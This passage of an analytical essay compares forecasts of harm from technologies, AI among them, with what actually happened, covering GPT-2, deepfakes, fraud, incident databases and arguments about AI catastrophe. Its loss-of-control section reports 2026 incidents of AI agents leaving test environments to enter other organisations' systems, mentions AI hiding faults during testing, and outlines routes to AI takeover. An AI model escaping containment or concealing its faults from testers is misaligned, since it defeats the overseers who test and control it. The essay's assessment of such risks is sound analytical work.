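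These predictions come mostly from reasoning about each group's interests, not from a systematic count of its forecasts. The insurers' row is the least certain because an insurer can gain from exaggerating harm if this frightens customers into buying cover, but can lose them if a competitor charges less.

Incentives influenced both sides of the 1950s dispute over nuclear weapons tests. Mazur writes that supporters of the tests, such as the physicist Edward Teller, played down the risk of fallout and that opponents played it up. The chemist Linus Pauling warned that tests releasing ten megatons' worth of fission products might kill 100,000 people. But Teller did not always make his own work look safe. In 1942 he had asked whether a bomb could ignite the air.

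Enthusiasts for technology tend to expect too much too soon. Luu, a software engineer, graded the predictions of well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed that 86% of his were right, but Luu put the figure at 7%. Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory, so his comparison of good and bad forecasting methods is less reliable than his grades for the futurists. Overestimating the speed of progress can also lead to excessive fear. Joy's warning about self-copying machines depended on an enthusiast's timetable. A forecaster who expected nanotechnology to advance slowly would have had less reason to panic.

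### Are the public too fearful and officials too calm?

These findings suggest that the public overestimates the harm from technology, while officials and companies underestimate it. Nuclear power fits this pattern fairly well. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, many opponents expected a serious reactor accident in their lifetimes that would kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. They were right to expect an accident but greatly overestimated the deaths. The engineers behind the official study estimated deaths more accurately but underestimated how often accidents would happen. In the table of fourteen forecasts, all three that underestimated the harm came from official bodies or the head of one.

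But officials and experts also made most of the forecasts that were too severe, from the 1937 estimate of air-raid deaths to warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

Official reassurance has sometimes been right as well. By 1951 American health authorities had endorsed adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, but voters usually rejected it in local referendums. Mazur thinks the evidence at the time was too thin and would not win approval today. Later research gave stronger evidence that fluoridation was safe. Health agencies were also right to keep recommending the MMR vaccine when parents lost confidence in it.

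The public has also often underestimated harm. Customers liked the X-ray machines in shoe shops, and householders bought CFC sprays and DDT. Few people in the 1990s worried as much about online fraud as about pornography or hackers. Discounting every public fear and raising every official estimate of harm would have made many of these forecasts worse.

Forecast errors may depend more on whose technology it is than on who makes the forecast. Officials overestimated the harm that enemy bombers and hostile hackers would do, but underestimated the risks of their own countries' reactors and financial markets. They may have feared attacks they had not prepared for and hoped that valuable industries were safe. The year 2000 bug does not fit this pattern, because many officials feared it even though it was in software that governments and companies had chosen for themselves. The pattern was also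 found in a small set of cases, so it needs to be tested on other forecasts.

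## Scoring the harms forecast for AI so far

It is too early to score most of the gravest forecasts about AI, but a few narrower ones are old enough to check. In 2018 a group of researchers described attacks that AI might soon make possible. In 2019 a company withheld a text generator because it feared misuse. Many people also expected *deepfakes* (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI) to flood the elections of 2024.

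### The model that OpenAI withheld

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a *language model*, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can therefore write. The company released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed four ways people could misuse such systems: writing misleading news, impersonating others, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and sending spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. OpenAI gave no probability or date for these misuses, and said it was not sure that withholding the model was right.

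Many specialists thought OpenAI was exaggerating the dangers of GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

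OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, ending with the full model in November 2019. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though the company admitted it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Withholding the full model was therefore probably preventing little harm by then. After November anyone could download it, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda is known to have followed.

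People did misuse GPT-2's successors. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had planned its defences largely around political disinformation and malicious software, and had not expected so much spam for dubious medical products or so many users acting out racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of texts because it feared long propaganda articles, but a pilot study found that the cap made little difference to rule-breaking. Later, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, spammers used a newer OpenAI model to write a unique message for each website they targeted, and went unnoticed for four months.

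The forecast was too severe for GPT-2, which did little known harm, but it was right about the kind of harm language models would do and came years before most of it. OpenAI's wording supports reading the forecast as a warning about language models in general, though its decision to withhold a model applied specifically to GPT-2. The company also meant that decision as a rehearsal for more dangerous models, and the lack of harm from GPT-2 is not evidence against rehearsing.

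### The attacks imagined in 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published a year before GPT-2, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their scenarios were due by February 2023. They called the scenarios illustrations and "not intended to be definitive forecasts". But the University of Cambridge's press office, in *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, said the work forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over the next decade. One of the researchers referred there to the next five to ten years. On the longest timescale, the scenarios are not due until 2028.

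| Scenario | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scam messages tailored to each victim, and chatbots that win people's trust | Organised scammers use chatbots to translate, write messages and invent personas | Right in kind and route |
| Hackers automate much of their work | A state-linked group used an AI coding tool to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Right in kind, but after 2023 |
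| Ransomware that keeps updating itself forces tens of millions of people to pay | No known attack on that scale | Too severe so far |
| An assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognises a minister's face | No known case | Too severe so far |
| Fake videos of state leaders | A deepfake of Ukraine's president told soldiers to surrender in March 2022 | Right in kind, with little effect |

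*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes the state-linked spying among its test cases. The spying came to light only because Anthropic, whose tool the hackers used, detected it. In 2018 there was no public evidence that anyone had attacked a computer system with AI, although 62% of those surveyed at a security conference expected it within a year. Brundage and colleagues warned that such attacks would be hard to tell from human work or simple automation, so the first one may have happened earlier than the public record suggests.

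"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) also made its predictions conditional on people failing to build adequate defences. Better defences may therefore partly explain why the ransomware epidemic it described did not happen. They are less likely to explain the absence of assassinations by robot, because few governments check cleaning machines for explosives. The scenarios were most accurate where AI made an existing crime cheaper to commit and least accurate where an attack needed new physical equipment.

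### The deepfake elections of 2024

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Few people who predicted many deepfakes said how many they expected or how many votes the deepfakes would change.

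Some people did try to deceive voters with AI. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. Before Taiwan's election, a fake video showed the US congressman Rob Wittman promising military support to a Taiwanese party. But Meta said after the year's main elections that AI content had made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have produced the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

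Covert campaigns had little success either. In May 2024, OpenAI reported finding five foreign influence operations that used its products. According to SC Media, the operations lacked sophistication and had minimal influence on the public. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reached a similar judgement about later Russian posts promoting the far-right party Alternative for Germany.

OpenAI and Meta assessed content that their own products had helped make or spread, and neither measured the effect on votes. Both could have missed a fake recording shared in private messages. Even so, the forecast of a flood of election deepfakes was too severe. Companies promised in February 2024 to restrict such deepfakes, which may have prevented some, but free image and voice tools remained easy to find. It is still unclear whether a deepfake changed the result of any close local race.

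### Sexual deepfakes, fraud and companion chatbots

Officials prepared for fake speeches, while people mostly used deepfakes to make pornography. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped sexual videos in 2017. Two years later the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% as pornography made without the subject's consent. Brundage and colleagues' scenarios included fake videos of leaders but no sexual images. In 2023 schoolboys in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into nudes. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, later made sexualised images of real people, some of them children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Journalists and victims had described this harm from the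 beginning, so it was missed only in the sense that those who could have acted discounted it.

Forecasters anticipated fraud better. Brundage and colleagues had imagined chatbots that hold long conversations and eventually pose as someone else on a video call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a call with deepfakes of his colleagues. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that scam groups in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria were using ChatGPT, and that some asked it to leave out em dashes to make the text look less like AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs of a foreign author. Others posed as law firms and US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

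Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI has added to fraud losses, because the same gangs were already stealing before they used chatbots. OpenAI says people use its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them. That ratio doesn't measure money, and one successful fraud can cost more than thousands of checks save.

*Companion chatbots*, which play the part of a friend or lover, do a kind of harm that doesn't require misuse. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old American boy sued Character.AI after he formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. Researchers were familiar with the danger before these products became popular with teenagers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 about how quickly people became emotionally involved with his very simple chatbot, ELIZA, and in 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned that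 users who treat language models as human may rely on them unsafely.

People dispute how much of the harm the chatbots caused, as they do for social media, and many factors contribute to any suicide. OpenAI's first plans concentrated on hostile propagandists, but some of the worst accusations against AI companies now concern harm to their own customers. That early focus fits the pattern in older forecasts, in which people feared what enemies would do with a technology more than what their own products would do.

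### What developers and researchers expected

Single forecasts can be unrepresentative, so Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared large collections of stated risks with reported harms. They took developers' views from *model cards*, the notes developers publish to describe a model's uses and limits. They downloaded about 460,000 cards from the website Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections held no real information. Removing duplicates left 2,863 risks.

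Rao and colleagues represented researchers' views with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 43 published frameworks. For actual harms, they used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The repository's compilers had already sorted their risks into seven categories by hand. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the same categories. When they tested the model on the repository, its labels matched the human ones in about five cases out of six.

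| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40% with the row below | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

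The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies. The combined figure for researchers is the total minus the other rows.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlooked harms that depend on how people behave. They say researchers focused on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15%.

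The evidence of misplaced attention is stronger for developers than for researchers. Malicious use accounted for 22% of incidents and received 17% of researchers' attention, but only 4% of developers'. Developers had a narrower task, however, since a model card describes one model and its faults. Their figures also reflect a lot of repeated text, because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others.

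These shares measure how often each risk was listed, not how often experts expected it to occur. A researcher who lists fraud as one of ten risks has not predicted that it will cause a tenth of the harm. The repository and the model cards also date from 2024 or earlier, when many of the incidents had already happened, so some entries describe known harms. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether experts could predict harms, though it is a good test of what they were paying attention to.

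### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That is 57% more than Rao and colleagues had 14 months earlier, but it doesn't mean AI became 57% more harmful, because a count of incidents depends on how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how much of the harm gets reported (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). If incidents double while use triples, and journalists report the same share as before, the harm per use has fallen by a third.

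The paper's own example shows how fragile the counts are. A search of the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Each of the 2024 entries described one person. For 2025, the estimated number of harmful conversations was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from three entries that each described many users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. The rise from two to at least ten thousand therefore mostly reflects a change in what the entries describe.

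Choosing different incidents also changes which harm looks most common. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) examined 133 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found mainly unreliable output and bias. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studied 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, and found that malicious use was common and that most incidents hurt people who had not used the system. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) used 200 media reports because earlier work had relied heavily on imagined scenarios.

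These collections rarely include slow harms. A newspaper can report that a chatbot gave one student a wrong answer, but a generation of students becoming worse at writing doesn't happen on a particular day. Li and colleagues point out that the databases define an incident as a single event, so damage that builds up over years has no entry. Victims may also keep a harm secret or never learn of it, as when a company's software wrongly rejects a job application. Researchers' concern about inequality and human agency could therefore be well founded even though few incidents match it.

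The same limits apply to the largest study of AI harms to children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. The most common specific harms were sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131). Another 79 incidents involved addiction or compulsive use, and 69 involved self-harm. The researchers attributed 779 incidents mainly to how people had deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse and 196 to faults in the model itself. In 146 cases they blamed overreliance or a design that made the system seem misleadingly human.

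If that is right, a company could test a model thoroughly and still miss most of the danger to children. However, two researchers often disagreed about the cause of an incident, and the team calls its findings on causes provisional. About 86% of the cases came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Li and colleagues had avoided this monitor because it collects reports automatically. Jiao and colleagues also warn that sexual images lead to police cases and headlines, while growing dependence on a chatbot usually happens in private. Their ranking therefore reflects what the public hears about, and may greatly understate how common dependence is.

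Incident databases cannot be used to test forecasts of catastrophe, because even if the risk of disaster were 2% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of no disaster in five years.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

A forecast of harm usually depends on a forecast of capability, since a system has to be able to do something before anyone can misuse it. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled. Both groups had thought the actual progress in AI unlikely:

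| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, a year after that gold-medal performance. The four results are not independent, because one surge in AI can raise all four. The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the results do not show that forecasters underestimate technology in general.

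More recent forecasters did better on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assessed forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress and took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Their median forecast for extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. They expected 62% on cybersecurity tasks, but the result was 82%.

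The forecasters were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annual revenue of three leading companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will be may still misjudge how people will use it or react to it. Similarly, the tools for making election deepfakes were available when expected, but far fewer deepfakes appeared than predicted.

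After a conference in 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that people worried about AI were distracting a charitable movement with a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, from April 2026, he called his earlier view an obvious mistake and said he now trusts the predictions of people worried about AI much more. He mentions a 2024 forecast that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. The actual figure was heading for $650 to $700 billion.

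Matthews is persuasive about AI's capabilities, but being right that AI would matter is different from being right that it will cause a disaster, and he notes that the people he met disagreed about the dangers. He also works for a foundation that funds AI safety, and he remembers the successful people from that conference more easily than those whose ideas failed. The tournament is a less selective test, and its participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risk of extinction. Even specialists keep revising their estimates of when AI will advance. FutureSearch describes how two people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had moved their estimates later and then in April 2026 brought them forward by about a year and a half.

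### Unemployment, biological weapons and loss of control

Mass unemployment, which Brundage and colleagues left out of their study as an indirect effect, has not happened so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting poor sales, or too low, because it leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI. Forecasts of mass unemployment mostly assume much more capable systems, so today's low rate is weak evidence against them.

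On biological weapons, the best experiment and the companies' assessments seem to conflict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But during 2025 OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from "medium" to "high", which the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had thought 30% likely. Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" rating can mean that a model gives meaningful help to people with basic training.

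The higher rating and the trial result can both be right, because a company may raise its rating as a precaution, before anyone has shown that AI advice makes a novice competent at lab work. With roughly 75 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025 that are now well out of date. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users got instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school student could follow. No one yet knows whether this adds to the danger or only makes existing information easier to find, and no publicly known biological attack has relied on AI.

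Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. In 2026 AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites incident reports from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Some of these incidents arose in cybersecurity tests, where testers ask agents to break into computers. Taken alone, those are better evidence of weak containment than of agents having their own aims. The incidents do confirm an early step in the path to loss of control that people had warned about. The later steps, in which an agent resists every attempt to shut it down and causes enormous damage, have not occurred.

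## Using the record to judge AI catastrophe scenarios

No AI system has permanently escaped human control or killed people on a vast scale, so nobody can yet tell whether the forecast that one will is correct. People argue about it partly by citing older warnings about other technologies, but they draw opposite conclusions from them.

### The argument from past false alarms

The more popular argument goes like this:

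1. Past predictions that a technology would bring doom failed.
2. Warnings of catastrophe from AI belong with those predictions.
3. Nothing important sets AI apart.
4. Warnings of catastrophe from AI will therefore probably fail too.

The crudest form of the argument rests on a single example. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee, according to a blogger writing as algon33. Critics answer that one groundless fear proves nothing about another, and that anyone could instead cite tobacco or leaded petrol, whose dangers were real. A general rule would require evidence that false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and the share of false alarms depends heavily on how people choose and count the cases.

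Even the warning about coffee wasn't clearly a false alarm, since kings feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and some people did. The blogger makes the same point about other mocked warnings, since mechanical looms did put textile workers out of work and books did make people memorise less poetry. The blogger's standard for a correct warning is loose, but the objection to listing these warnings as simple mistakes is fair.

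*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) offers better evidence for the first premise. Mokyr and his colleagues studied three old fears: that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment, that they would dehumanise work, and that growth would end. They found little sign of widespread long-term unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, when people complained more about long hours and child labour. In their summary for the LSE, they concede that by many estimates labourers' wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with rising productivity, so a weaver who expected machines to make him poorer may have been right for the rest of his career. None of the three fears was about extinction, so the study is useful for judging forecasts of mass unemployment from AI but provides little evidence about forecasts that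 AI will kill everyone.

Ben Landau-Taylor's cases in Palladium are closer to AI catastrophe scenarios because they concern the end of civilisation. In the pattern he describes, intellectuals first show that some danger would be fatal if taken to its extreme. Some of them then use looser arguments to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, and journalists and activists drop the remaining caveats. He thinks AI fits this pattern and that there is strong public demand for such stories.

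People's enjoyment of frightening stories may explain why a fear becomes popular, but a story they enjoy can also be true. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. He also thinks technology has become more destructive over time, so civilisation is closer to destroying itself than it was in 1918.

### Past warnings of extinction

Most old fears of technology were much milder than the gravest fears about AI. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, but no credible expert is known to have predicted that railways would end humanity. Of the fourteen forecasts compared earlier, only two described the destruction of all life: the 1942 fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Bill Joy's warning about self-copying machines.

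A few other warnings came close to predicting extinction:

| Warning | Did builders of the technology give it? | Probability of extinction | Did events test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition (1942) | Yes | None calculated | Yes, nuclear explosions did not ignite the air |
| Cobalt bombs (1950) | Yes, the physicist Leo Szilard | None | No, nobody built one |
| Nuclear winter (1980s) | Mostly other scientists | No agreed figure | No, there was no nuclear war |
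| Self-copying nanomachines (1986 and 2000) | An advocate of the technology, then a computer scientist | None | No, nobody built one |
| Particle colliders (around 2000) | No, the builders thought them safe | Physicists calculated tiny upper limits | Yes, the colliders ran safely |

Three of the five worst cases have never been tested. Szilard warned that a nuclear bomb designed to spread radioactive cobalt could produce fallout lethal for years. Nobody has built one, so the absence of such fallout is not evidence against his warning. Landau-Taylor's argument that weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the whole Earth is a better reason for doubt.

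He also disputes nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine. Smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. However, the 2017 smoke did reach the stratosphere, and some climate scientists still defend the theory. These arguments are based on physics, so their strength does not depend on whether earlier predictions of catastrophe came true.

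Warnings about AI come from people developing the technology and include human extinction, a combination that was rare in older warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran later that year, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Landau-Taylor argues that even many such guesses together provide no information about whether or when such a catastrophe will happen.

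AI companies' warnings can also be read in more than one way. Sceptics suspect the companies of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to attract investors. Thomas Edison spread fear of a rival's product, alternating current, for commercial reasons. Companies that warn about their own products take a more unusual risk, though they might still gain if the warnings lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

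The argument depends most on its third premise, that nothing important sets AI apart. The economist Amar Bhidé wrote in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI* that AI has more in common with slowly evolving technologies such as telephony and vaccines than with nuclear weapons. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian MPs that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong. But he called AI "different in kind" because a system that thinks as people do could automate automation itself. History can't settle this disagreement, because no earlier technology could do what Bourgon describes.

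When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing it would create a black hole, physicists could give detailed reasons why it would not, and nearly all of them accepted those reasons. AI researchers have no comparable safety argument that most of them accept. The main reason for confidence about the collider is therefore missing for AI, though this doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

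Some people also count AI warnings as failures too early. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast runs until 2043.

### The argument from missed harms

The opposite argument starts from asbestos and the ozone hole:

1. People often missed or discounted the serious harms of new technologies.
2. AI's harms are no easier to foresee.
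3. AI's harms will therefore probably exceed what people imagine.

Mokyr, an optimist about technology, supports the first premise. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025), he says that new inventions often do something nobody had expected, citing fossil fuels, leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs. But health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s and about asbestos even earlier. These two cases are better evidence that people in power ignore warnings than that nobody can foresee harm.

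People who disagree about most other things accept the second premise. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is abnormal because some of its risks surprise even its developers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject his conclusion that governments need extraordinary powers over it, but they also describe AI's effects as unforeseeable in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

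The ozone case doesn't show that the harm from AI could be more severe than anyone has imagined. In 1974 nobody had imagined a hole in the ozone layer, so the reality could be worse than the forecast. With AI, people have already imagined extinction, and also a future of permanent suffering, which some philosophers think would be worse. People can't underestimate the severity of a worst case that includes everyone's death, but they can underestimate its probability, miss the route by which it happens, or overlook smaller harms.

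In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes a neglected route to catastrophe. He assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody builds an AI with limitless ambitions. Even then, he argues, several moderate harms could make one another worse by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment could cause unrest, and disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what to do about it. Repeated cyberattacks could use up money and attention, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity, and rich people might be too well protected from these harms to notice them.

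Bales describes three ways a society in that state could reach catastrophe. A small group could take permanent control, or people could gradually hand most decisions to competing AI systems and then be unable to take back control. An AI could also seize power, and it would need less ability to do so than in a healthy society.

Bales says only that this is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, and he mentions but sets aside interactions that would reduce harm, such as an early accident that leads to careful regulation, so his paper can't show that the total risk is high. It is a good answer to anyone who finds a flaw in one AI takeover scenario and concludes that there is no danger. People tend to neglect causes missing from the list in front of them, as the car mechanics did with the shortened fault tree. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of three independent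 routes, the total is about 3%. If unlisted routes add the same amount of risk, the total is nearly 6%.

Smaller harms are easy to overlook when extinction dominates the discussion. A government could, for example, take the risk of extinction very seriously and still do nothing about sexual deepfakes.

### Two reference classes for one probability

How the record changes a forecaster's probability depends on which past cases the forecaster compares with AI. A simple way to combine the researchers' median of 5% with the record is to treat it as one catastrophe in 20 earlier cases, then add the cases from the record to the count.

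Predicted technological apocalypses are one possible reference class. Landau-Taylor names thirteen besides AI, counting blast, fallout and nuclear winter separately, and none has happened. Adding these thirteen to the record gives one catastrophe in 33 cases, or 3%.

People who see advanced AI as a rival intelligence might prefer a different reference class, the other human species that shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. There were at least four, including the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, and all of them died out. Adding these four to the record gives five catastrophes in 24 cases, or 21%.

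| | If the 5% counts as 20 cases | If it counts as 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 5% |
| After adding thirteen predicted apocalypses | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| After adding four extinct human species | 20.8% | 8.7% |

Both classes have serious faults. Several of the thirteen apocalypses are versions of nuclear war, so they are not independent. The list also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it. If the question is how dangerous advanced AI would be once built, only predictions whose conditions were met should count. That leaves perhaps five (the weapons of the Second World War, population growth, the use of resources, pollution and particle colliders), which lower the estimate only to 4%.

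Scientists disagree about how far *Homo sapiens* caused the other species' extinction, and the Neanderthals and Denisovans left descendants by interbreeding. AI systems also differ from *Homo sapiens* in being designed by the species they might threaten. Including the seven living species of great ape, which are all endangered but have so far survived alongside people, lowers the 21% to 16%.

Changing the reference class therefore changes the estimate about sevenfold, with no new evidence about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI risk has "no useful reference class" and that probabilities of catastrophe are personal judgements. If they are right, both the alarming estimates and the argument from past false alarms fail, because both need AI to belong to a class. But anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention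 still has to treat the risk as large or small, so publishing the estimate under each class seems more useful than refusing to give one.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the past is a good guide to how quickly a technology spreads. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning something like electricity, which changed the world but was controlled by people and adopted over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be very fast, from building useful products and from getting organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after the first power station, until owners rebuilt the factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

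They believe this slowness also limits harm. A company would not normally give an AI control of anything important until it had worked well on less important tasks, and an AI that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early. An AI might hide its faults during testing, but they regard this as an engineering problem that researchers can detect and fix, partly with the help of other AI. Any one system would also be subject to audits, financial controls and safety rules. They call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong aims a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later ruled out a collision.

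Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to feel safe from attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Against attacks, they rely instead on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and fixing it faster, and governments did not need to restrict access to computers.

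Slow adoption doesn't prevent harm that occurs before adoption. The AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 came from test environments, so no customer had to adopt them first. Those incidents did little damage compared with a catastrophe, but they show that some risks arise while developers are still checking whether a system is safe.

### Time to learn from failures

Critics of this view can reply that societies recovered from past harms because they had time to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples support this. People have had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport, and in the first decades of the car, few thought manufacturers were responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators might be too late if people adopted AI very quickly, though as of April 2025 they had seen no such case with serious consequences.

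*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Suppose a country needs five years after each serious accident to change its rules and practices, and three accidents to get them right. It can manage a technology whose accidents grow from minor to catastrophic over twenty years. If the accidents become catastrophic within four years, the country will still be responding to the first one when the catastrophe happens.

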